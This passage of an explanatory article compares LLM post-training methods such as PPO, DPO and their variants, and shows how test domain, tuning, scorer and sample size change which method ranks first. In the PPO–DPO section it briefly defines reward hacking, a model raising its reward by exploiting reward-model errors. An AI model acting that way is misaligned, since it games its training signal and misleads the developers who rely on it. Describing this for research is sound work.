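# How the choice of test domain decides which alignment technique looks better

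## What does it mean for one alignment method to beat another?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. For language models, much of that work happens in post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Researchers have proposed dozens of post-training methods, and a paper that introduces a new one usually reports that it outscores its rivals on some set of tests. The tests, models, training data and scoring rules vary from paper to paper, so one method can score higher on mathematics problems and the other on conversation. A claim that one method beats another leaves out the details needed to tell whether such a reversal is real and what caused it.

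### The methods

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question with whatever tends to follow it on the internet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe for turning such a model into an assistant. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example questions with good answers. Developers then gather preference data by having people or other models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by how much people would like it. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely.

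Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a well-known optimizer for that last step. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can also reward correct answers without a model of anyone's preferences.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Describing the result takes at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, disguised or not, that the model answers, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it declines.

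All of these methods rely on someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. The overseer can't do this when the model's knowledge exceeds their own, so some researchers study how a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) can still reach correct verdicts with help from stronger models. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers to the judge. In consultancy, one strong model argues for a single answer, which may be wrong.

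### What a comparison holds fixed

Any comparison involves choices about seven things: the methods, the base model they start from, the training data, the tuning budget (the effort spent finding good settings for each method), the baseline for measuring improvement, the test domain (the kind of task or prompt), and the scorer (the model, rubric and threshold that turn a response into a benchmark score). The setup is everything on this list except the methods and the test domain.

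*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight methods in one codebase, on one family of fairly small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The aim was to vary only the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. Of the five methods run at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO, came last at the smaller size (38.7%) and first at the larger (85.8%). The 7-billion runs also used LoRA, which updates only a small number of added weights, though a check at 3 billion parameters found that LoRA made no detectable difference at that size. Because the test domain stayed the same, this reversal came from the change in setup and is not evidence that the choice of domain affects the ranking.

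The training data also differed. SFT learned from reference solutions, while the preference methods learned from pairs the model itself had generated, so comparing SFT with DPO also compares two kinds of data. This is hard to avoid because the methods need different inputs.

Tuning budgets are easier to overlook. According to Lambert, DPO produced no clearly influential model for several months after its publication in May 2023, and the models that changed this in the autumn all depended on a lower learning rate. An honest comparison run that summer could have found DPO mediocre just because the learning rate was too high. Li used the same learning rate for every method, but a rate that suits one loss function may suit another badly.

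How impressive a score is depends on the baseline. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT raised the score on GSM8K from 31.2% to 54.4%. At 7 billion, the starting model already scored 75.8%, and SFT raised that by only 0.6 points, to 76.4%.

The scorer can matter more than all of this. Li's main scorer accepted an answer only in a prescribed format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model got 10.7% under that rule and 62.9% under a looser one that searched the response for the answer. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher, which cut the lead to about 0.6 of a point, so most of SimPO's apparent advantage in arithmetic at that size came from better formatting.

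### Flips, changes in size, and ties

A ranking flip means that A beats B in one domain and B beats A in another, each by more than chance would explain.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for longer, with groups of patients instead of test domains. Gail and Simon (*Biometrics*, 1985) used the term qualitative or crossover interaction for cases where one treatment works better for some subsets of patients and the alternative works better for others. Tranexamic acid seems to be such a case. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, cite a trial in which the drug lowered the risk of bleeding to death when doctors gave it within three hours of an injury and raised it when they gave it later.

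*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* cites a large meta-analysis which found that tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, helps patients with and without estrogen receptors on their tumors, but helps those with the receptors more. The benefit changes in size but not in direction. That distinction is also what matters most when choosing an alignment method. If method A leads method B by 12 points in one domain and by 2 in another, A is the better choice for both. If B leads in one of them, the choice depends on what the model is for.

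Two methods tie when the difference between their scores is too small to distinguish from chance, even if one scores higher. A test's spread is the gap between its best and worst methods' scores. When the spread is tiny, the whole ranking may consist of ties.

### How large a difference has to be

In an invented example, method A answers 70% of the questions in domain 1 correctly and method B answers 60%. In domain 2, A gets 50% and B gets 58%. Whether this apparent reversal in ranking is real depends on how many questions there were.

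Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a method answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that score, its typical distance from the score on the whole pool, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error of the difference between the scores of methods A and B is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. A difference usually counts as "more than chance" if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

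With 500 questions per domain, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points in domain 1 and 3.1 points in domain 2, so both leads pass. With 200 questions per domain, the standard errors grow to 4.7 and 5.0 points. A's 10-point lead still passes narrowly, but B's 8-point lead does not.

| | A | B | Lead | 95% interval for the lead, 500 questions | 95% interval for the lead, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
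| Domain 1 | 70 | 60 | A by 10 | 4.1 to 15.9 | 0.7 to 19.3 |
| Domain 2 | 50 | 58 | B by 8 | 1.8 to 14.2 | −1.7 to 17.7 |

So on 200 questions, A wins in domain 1 and ties with B in domain 2. The tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good in domain 2, because the interval includes both a small lead for A and a very large one for B. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against concluding that two treatments are equivalent in a subset of cancer patients because the result there is non-significant, or that subsets differ because only one has a significant result.

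Comparing the two methods question by question gives a more precise result from 200 questions. Both methods normally face the same questions and tend to fail on the hard ones, so this comparison removes the part of the noise that comes from how hard the questions happened to be. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error shrinks by $2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on individual questions. With $r = 0.5$, the standard error in domain 2 drops from 5.0 to 3.5 points, and B's 8-point lead passes the significance threshold with no change in the scores or the number of questions.

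How much this helps depends on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. To tell apart two models that score near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points. Pairing the questions reduces that to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. On most of the tests Wang examined, this variation added more noise than the choice of questions did after pairing. For a test where answers don't vary this way, Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 970 questions.

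Miller also gives an invented table of a kind common in AI papers. One model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and its rival leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and by 2.7 on a multilingual test of grade-school mathematics. With the right standard errors, only the first model's lead is distinguishable from zero (1.2 to 3.8 points), so the table shows one win and two ties, which is not evidence that the ranking changes between tests. HumanEval is small, and the multilingual test's 2,500 questions are translations of 250 problems, so they carry less information than 2,500 independent questions would.

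The same thing happens with real data. On GSM8K, Li's methods at 1.5 billion parameters had a spread of 19.3 points, with a form of reinforcement learning first and SimPO last. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, reinforcement learning fell to fourth place and SimPO rose to second. Li describes the ranking as inverted, but the spread on MATH was only 0.54 points. A score of 27% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6, so in an unpaired comparison two such scores have to differ by about 1.7 points to be statistically significant. A paired comparison could make the gap between first and last place significant only if those two models agreed on nearly every question. By the definition above, then, the ranking did not flip. There is a large lead on GSM8K and a five-way tie on MATH, so a team that cared only about competition mathematics could have picked any of the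 five methods.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that two tests of the same model can produce scores that differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

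"Chance" can refer to different things. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger set of questions like them. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the exact questions but not on the larger set. A claim about a domain is about the larger set, so it needs the wider error bars.

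A claim about a method also requires repeated training runs, because the same method can produce different models. Training again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices in a run) gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score. Adding test questions doesn't measure this variation. In Li's runs, the standard deviation across seeds for DPO was about 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion, though the second figure comes from only two runs. Li discovered late in the project that a fault in the handling of seeds had made supposedly different runs identical, which hid this variation.

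### What an average leaves out

Papers often combine scores from several domains into one average. In the invented case with equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 59, so A wins. If domain 1 has a weight of 40% instead, B wins by 58.8 to 58.0.

The weight at which the winner changes is easy to find. Let $a$ be A's lead in domain 1, $b$ be B's lead in domain 2, and $w$ the weight of domain 1. A's lead in the average is

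$$w\,a - (1-w)\,b$$

and setting this to zero gives the break-even weight

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Here the two methods' weighted averages tie when domain 1 makes up 8/18, or 44%, of what matters. A has the higher average above that share, and B does below it. A method that leads in both domains has the higher average under every weighting.

These weights can be set without anyone choosing them, because pooling all the questions into one percentage weights each domain by its number of questions. If domain 1 had 200 questions and domain 2 had 500, domain 1 would get a weight of 29% and B would win by almost 3 points, even if domain 2 had more questions only because they were easier to collect. Equal weights are also a choice, and they rarely match the mix of requests that a deployed model receives.

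The break-even weight is also a rough estimate. With 500 questions per domain, the difference between the two averages could be due to chance whenever domain 1 gets between about 15% and 69% of the weight. That range includes equal weighting, so A's one-point lead there is effectively a tie, even though each domain on its own has a clear winner.

### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two methods it helps to have one number for how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau works by counting pairs. Take every pair of methods, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number that stand in opposite orders. Without ties,

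$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. The share of pairs that change order is $D/(C+D)$, and tau equals 1 minus twice that share, so the share is $(1-\tau)/2$. At a tau of 0.6, one pair in five changes order. At a tau of 0, half of them do, the same as the average when one ranking is shuffled at random.

In Li's comparison of five methods, the order on GSM8K was reinforcement learning, SFT, KTO (another preference method), DPO, SimPO. On MATH it was SFT, SimPO, KTO, reinforcement learning, DPO. Of the ten pairs, five keep their order and five reverse it, so tau is 0, the same value as the rank correlation that Li reports. But the spread on MATH was only half a point, so nothing in the scores distinguishes these five reversals from noise. Tau gives a reversed pair the same weight whether the scores differ by 20 points or by 0.02. A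 low value can therefore mean that two domains reward different methods, or that the scores in one domain are too close to separate the methods. The same caution applies to Kendall's W, a related measure for more than two rankings, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports as 0.10 across four benchmarks.

### A test for flips

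Gail and Simon then built a statistical test for crossover interactions that applies to AI comparisons with little change. The test starts by assuming there is no flip, meaning that either A is at least as good as B in every domain or B is at least as good as A in every domain. To show a flip, the data must rule out both possibilities. Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure as two one-sided tests, each at the usual 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests because a flip counts only if both tests reject.

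*Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) shows how to test for a flip between two domains. When the leads point in opposite directions, the test takes the weaker one, measured in standard errors, and halves its ordinary p-value (the probability of a lead at least that large, in either direction, if the methods were equal). In the invented case, the weaker lead is B's in domain 2. The p-value for a flip is about 0.005 with 500 questions and 0.054 with 200, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. These p-values would be the same even if A's lead in domain 1 were 40 points, because the test uses only the weaker lead.

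Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) explain the procedure for more domains in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*. One divides each lead by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for the domains where A leads and those where B leads. Both sums must exceed a critical value, which grows with the number of domains because each added domain is another opportunity for a lead to arise by chance.

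*Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalyzes Gail and Simon's own example, a breast cancer trial with 1,260 patients that compared two drug combinations in four subgroups defined by age and hormone receptor level. Measured by the share of patients free of disease after three years, one combination led by 16 percentage points in one subgroup and the other led by 5 to 15 points in the remaining three. Calculated from the figures that Boos and colleagues give, the smaller of the two sums is 4.3, which is below the 5.4 needed to confirm a crossover with four subgroups. Measured by relative hazard, which compares how fast the disease returns, the smaller sum is 6.5, so the test does confirm a crossover. The two calculations cover the same patients and drugs and differ only in the outcome measure, which an AI researcher would call the scorer.

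Apparent reversals often fail this test. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) examines a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. An ordinary test for interaction, which looks for any difference in the size of the effect, was significant (p = 0.03). The Gail–Simon test was not (p > 0.2), because a 2-point gap among some 650 women is too small to distinguish from no difference. The trial supports a benefit for men and no visible effect for women, but it does not show that cooling harms women.

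However, the Gail–Simon test misses many real reversals. Boos and colleagues imagine a trial with ten centers, large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average benefit. In two of the centers, the treatment does harm as large as the average benefit. The test would detect this reversal at most 35% of the time. In their simulations of six patterns of true reversal, its detection rate ranged from 4% to 76%. Failure to confirm a reversal is therefore weak evidence against one, especially when the reversed domain is a small part of the test set.

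The test also assumes that the subgroups are independent, which fits AI comparisons less well than medical ones, where the subgroups contain different patients. When researchers train one model per method and test it in every domain, an unlucky training run affects all of that model's scores. Researchers could detect this by repeating the training several times for each method, but not by testing on more questions.

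### Many comparisons in one table

A table of ten methods contains 45 pairs. If all ten methods were equally good, about half of those pairs would rank in opposite orders on any two tests, because only noise would determine the order. Such reversals are nearly as common when the real differences are small. If A is 2 points better than B everywhere, with scores near 50%, B will still finish ahead about a third of the time on an unpaired test of 200 questions. A reader who looks for reversals in a large table will therefore find many.

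Requiring statistical significance removes most of these false flips, but not all. Suppose A really beats B in one domain and the two are exactly equal in 20 others. In each of the 20, B has a "significant" lead by chance 2.5% of the time. The probability that this happens at least once is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%, and the result will look just like a flip.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 20 domains, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of a false flip in the example falls from 40% to about 2.5%. Li applied the correction when he compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, which lowered the threshold to about 0.0026. The highest-scoring variant, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead with a p-value of 0.013. This would have counted as a significant improvement in a paper about ORPO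 alone, but it missed the corrected threshold. The stricter threshold is justified because, even if none of the variants differed from DPO, 19 independent comparisons would have a 62% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The Gail–Simon test's critical value accounts for the number of domains but not the number of method pairs, so a researcher who runs the test on all 45 pairs has to correct for that separately. Every such correction makes real differences harder to detect, and the test was already weak at detecting them. The correction should also count comparisons the researchers ran but left out of the paper. A flip between two methods across two domains needs no correction if the researchers named all four beforehand, but the same flip with the same p-value is much weaker evidence if somebody found it by searching through 45 pairs.

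## Does reinforcement learning (PPO) beat direct preference optimization (DPO), and on which tasks?

Several studies since 2024 have compared PPO and DPO, with conflicting results. PPO led on average in two 2024 studies, and DPO led in a larger one from 2025. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in setup, particularly whether DPO trains on a fixed set of answers or on new ones, and how well the researchers tuned PPO.

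### The shared objective

Both methods start from a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives that answer. The goal is to find the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were improbable under the reference. The penalty limits reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward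 by exploiting errors in the reward model without giving better answers.

### How PPO works

PPO needs a reward model first. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Developers fit $r$ so that the preferences in their data become as probable as possible. Then a loop begins:

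1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value model, predicts what score to expect. The amount by which the actual result beats the prediction is the advantage, $A$.
4. The optimizer makes tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does this by maximizing $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big)$, where $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra, which keeps each update small.
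5. The updated model writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

### How DPO works

DPO uses the fact that the shared objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute in practice, cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

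$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and the average is over the preference pairs in the dataset. Training requires no reward model, value model or newly generated answers.

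With $\beta=0.1$, both ratios start at 1 and the loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. It also falls to 0.626 if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Both answers have then lost probability to answers outside the dataset, and the loss does not measure whether those are any good.

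### Why the results can differ

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove this using an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, so a model that never gives the second answer but gives the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss. PPO can't produce that model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives.

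The example is extreme, since a preference that holds with certainty implies an unlimited difference in reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with bounded rewards in *The Importance of Online Data*. They show that DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only under global coverage, which requires a constant $C$ such that $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\le C$ for every possible model $\pi$. In effect, the reference model, which supplies the training answers in their analysis, must give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Reinforcement learning needs this bound only for models within a limited KL distance of the reference, because it measures the KL penalty on newly written answers and can therefore keep the model within that distance.

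These results concern guarantees, and DPO can do well without them. A neural network trained to prefer one answer also becomes more likely to give similar ones, and Song and colleagues show that this can make good answers that are missing from the data more likely. The dataset also limits PPO, because its reward model is trained on the same pairs and can overrate answers unlike those in the data.

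The quality of the reward model is therefore just as important. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, PPO-style training and DPO tie if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy. If only the language model is too limited, PPO-style training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can win.

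When data is limited, training a separate reward model can also be more accurate than DPO. The reward model only has to score finished answers, while DPO has to learn how much each word contributes to the rest of the answer. Shi and colleagues study a simplified two-word task with $n$ preference pairs and $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. They prove that DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a separate reward model can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$, which is much smaller when few features affect the reward.

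Another test of the theory used a 774-million-parameter model and preference data about safety. With an accurate reward model and half of the language model's layers frozen, reinforcement learning beat an online version of DPO. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable language model, DPO won. The task was the same both times, so the setup caused the reversal.

### Dialogue and competitive programming

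Xu and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO on tasks with very different rewards. In dialogue, PPO used a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward in programming was 10 if the code passed every test case and 0 otherwise. They tried both ordinary DPO and an iterated version, in which the model writes new answers between rounds of training.

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
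|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dialogue, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved within 5 tries | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems solved with 10 submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. Distinguishing a lead of that size from chance takes about 190 prompts. On CodeContests, PPO led by 22.4 points, and the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO beat plain DPO on every task, and only the size of its lead varied. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety, where both scored close to 100%, but its answers were much less helpful.

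PPO's strong results in programming may reflect model size and reward quality rather than the task itself. The programming models had 34 billion parameters and the dialogue models 7 billion, and the test cases gave PPO a nearly perfect reward signal. Shi and colleagues cite these experiments as support for their prediction that an accurate reward favors reinforcement learning. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to the weak reward model used there.

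Tuning mattered even more. With a standard implementation and a small batch size, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the score of the model it started from. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. In dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. If Xu and colleagues had stopped at the standard implementation, they would have reported that PPO beats iterated DPO in dialogue but loses to it by 16 points on introductory programming. The ranking would have seemed to flip between domains because of poor tuning that only showed up in one of them.

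DPO was just as sensitive to its data. On the safety task, its share of safe answers rose from 55.4% to 71.8% when the starting model first trained on safe answers from the same dataset. It reached 95.8% after the researchers also removed pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe. These changes closed most of the 44-point gap between PPO and the first DPO model without changing the DPO loss.

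### The same data and base model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, in June 2024. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 family with each method on five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but lower by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods were within 0.1 of a point of each other in factuality and instruction following.

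Those averages look like a flip between coding and truthfulness. The results for each dataset are less tidy:

| PPO's score minus DPO's, by training data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

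PPO's average lead over DPO in safety depends on one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Without it, PPO trails DPO by 0.2 points on average. The dataset consists of votes by visitors to a public website, who seem to have often preferred toxic answers. Training on it lowered safety under both methods, but much more under DPO.

PPO's lead is most consistent in coding, where it beats DPO on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues report statistical significance (p < 0.05) only for PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points. The same kind of paired test across datasets gives a p-value of about 0.054 for coding and 0.20 for truthfulness. To test for a flip, where PPO is better at coding but DPO is better at truthfulness, we halve the p-value of the weaker lead, which gives 0.10. This evidence is suggestive at best, and it is weaker still because coding and truthfulness were chosen after seeing the results for all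 six categories.

Whether PPO trails DPO in truthfulness also depends on the setup. With UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO led in truthfulness too. In a later run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO trailed DPO in truthfulness by 1.8 points with a small reward model and led by 1.4 with a large one. PPO's coding advantage, the steadiest result with Llama 2, essentially disappeared in that run, with PPO 0.3 points ahead using the small reward model and 0.6 behind using the large one.

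### When DPO also trains on new answers

If DPO's main handicap is its fixed set of answers, new answers should help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping the DPO loss and changing only how often the latest version of the model replaces the one that writes the training answers. Offline DPO never replaces that model, while online DPO replaces it after every update. The paper compared both with GRPO, a relative of PPO that drops the value model and scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt.

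All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following with GPT-4 as the judge, the scores in the same order were 27.3%, 53.2%, 83.1% and 75.2%. Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models in both domains. In mathematics, replacing the model that generates the training answers only every 100 updates worked about as well as online DPO, which suggests that the answers only need to come from a fairly recent version of the model.

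Offline DPO improved the mathematics score in Lanchantin and colleagues' study, where a program checked the answers, as it did in Xu and colleagues' programming tasks. So offline DPO does not always fail when the reward is exact, although it fell to 0% on CodeContests. One difference is that Lanchantin and colleagues built the offline pairs from the starting model's own answers, whereas the CodeContests pairs came from solutions already in the dataset.

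The ranking of online DPO and GRPO is less stable. Online DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval, but GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Both leads exceed the reported sampling error. Both benchmarks test instruction following, though the judge also changed and each method had only one training run.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (November 2025), with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. A 7-billion-parameter judge model then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts. Against the starting model, DPO won 69% of the time on both tasks, while PPO won 58% of the time on summarization and 59% on dialogue.

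DPO's leads of 11 and 10 points are only just larger than chance would explain with 200 prompts, but DPO is ahead on both tasks. Both 2024 studies found the opposite order. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that PPO beats DPO on a fixed dataset. Tuning may also explain the difference, because they varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty and the randomness of its sampled answers, but not its batch size, which made a large difference for Xu and colleagues.

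The top of the ranking was largely stable. DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline (an older and simpler reinforcement learning method) all had win rates between 68% and 75% on both tasks. Across all 18 entries, Kendall's tau between the tasks is 0.61 excluding ties, so about one pair in five changes order. More than half of those changes involve IPO or GPO, two relatives of DPO. IPO fell from 69% in summarization to 51% in dialogue, and GPO fell from 64% to 49%. IPO led PPO by 11 points in summarization but trailed it by 8 in dialogue. A test for this reversal gives a p-value of about 0.053, before any correction for the 153 pairs in the table.

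The judge is a bigger concern than the number of prompts, because it was right only 70% of the time and its mistakes probably weren't random. If they were, a method that won every comparison would still score only about 70%, so DPO's 69% would mean that it almost never lost to the starting model. It is more likely that the judge favored something the training had encouraged, such as a certain style, and more prompts would not correct that.

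### Five qualities instead of one score

All of these win rates combine different reasons for preferring an answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a workshop paper from March 2026, Janiak, Moska and colleagues score five qualities separately. One is proactivity, which means that a model refusing a harmful request also explains the danger or offers a safe alternative. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on general instructions and safety data, then tested each resulting model on prompts like those in training and on prompts from other datasets. For every quality except diversity, a larger model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

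| Score (%), PPO / DPO | Prompts like those in training | First new dataset | Second new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 77.6 / 76.5 | 58.9 / 66.2 | 75.4 / 85.0 |
| Conciseness | 62.1 / 43.1 | 56.1 / 25.6 | 55.0 / 29.6 |
| Safety | 95.9 / 96.6 | 86.2 / 91.7 | 98.4 / 98.0 |
| Proactivity | 67.2 / 94.0 | 46.1 / 63.2 | 32.8 / 74.7 |
| Diversity | 48.0 / 47.4 | 53.6 / 52.2 | 49.8 / 49.0 |

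PPO beats DPO on conciseness but loses to it on proactivity, with gaps of 17 to 42 points that are too large to be sampling error. Janiak and colleagues link both results to the DPO model's long answers, which help when it refuses a harmful request and hurt when someone asks a simple question. The conciseness scores are the least reliable, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only 63% of them, compared with 98% on whether a model had answered a harmful request.

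New prompts changed the gap between PPO and DPO on some qualities but didn't reverse their order on any. In factuality, the two tied on familiar prompts, and DPO led by 7 and 10 points on two new datasets. On a third, of Reddit posts to summarize, they tied in both factuality and conciseness. DPO answered fewer harmful requests than PPO on familiar prompts (1.5% against 5.2%) and on the first new dataset (11.0% against 17.9%). They tied on the second.

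KTO's safety depended much more on the prompts. On harmful requests like those in training, the KTO model answered 4.0% and the PPO model 5.2%. On the two new datasets, the KTO model answered 28.6% and 34.3%, against 17.9% and 2.0% for the PPO model. KTO's small lead on familiar prompts barely exceeds sampling error and could vanish in a second training run, so this is weak evidence that the ranking reverses between familiar and new prompts. PPO's 32-point lead on the second new dataset is much harder to attribute to chance, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed it.

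## Do the variants of DPO differ from one another?

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of DPO variants, usually reporting that the new version beats the original. Four of the best known are IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. When one team trains several of them under the same conditions, most comparisons are ties, and the larger differences often come from model size or tuning. The clearest reversals in ranking appear in safety tests, which few of these studies ran.

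### What each variant changes

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on a single quantity, which measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

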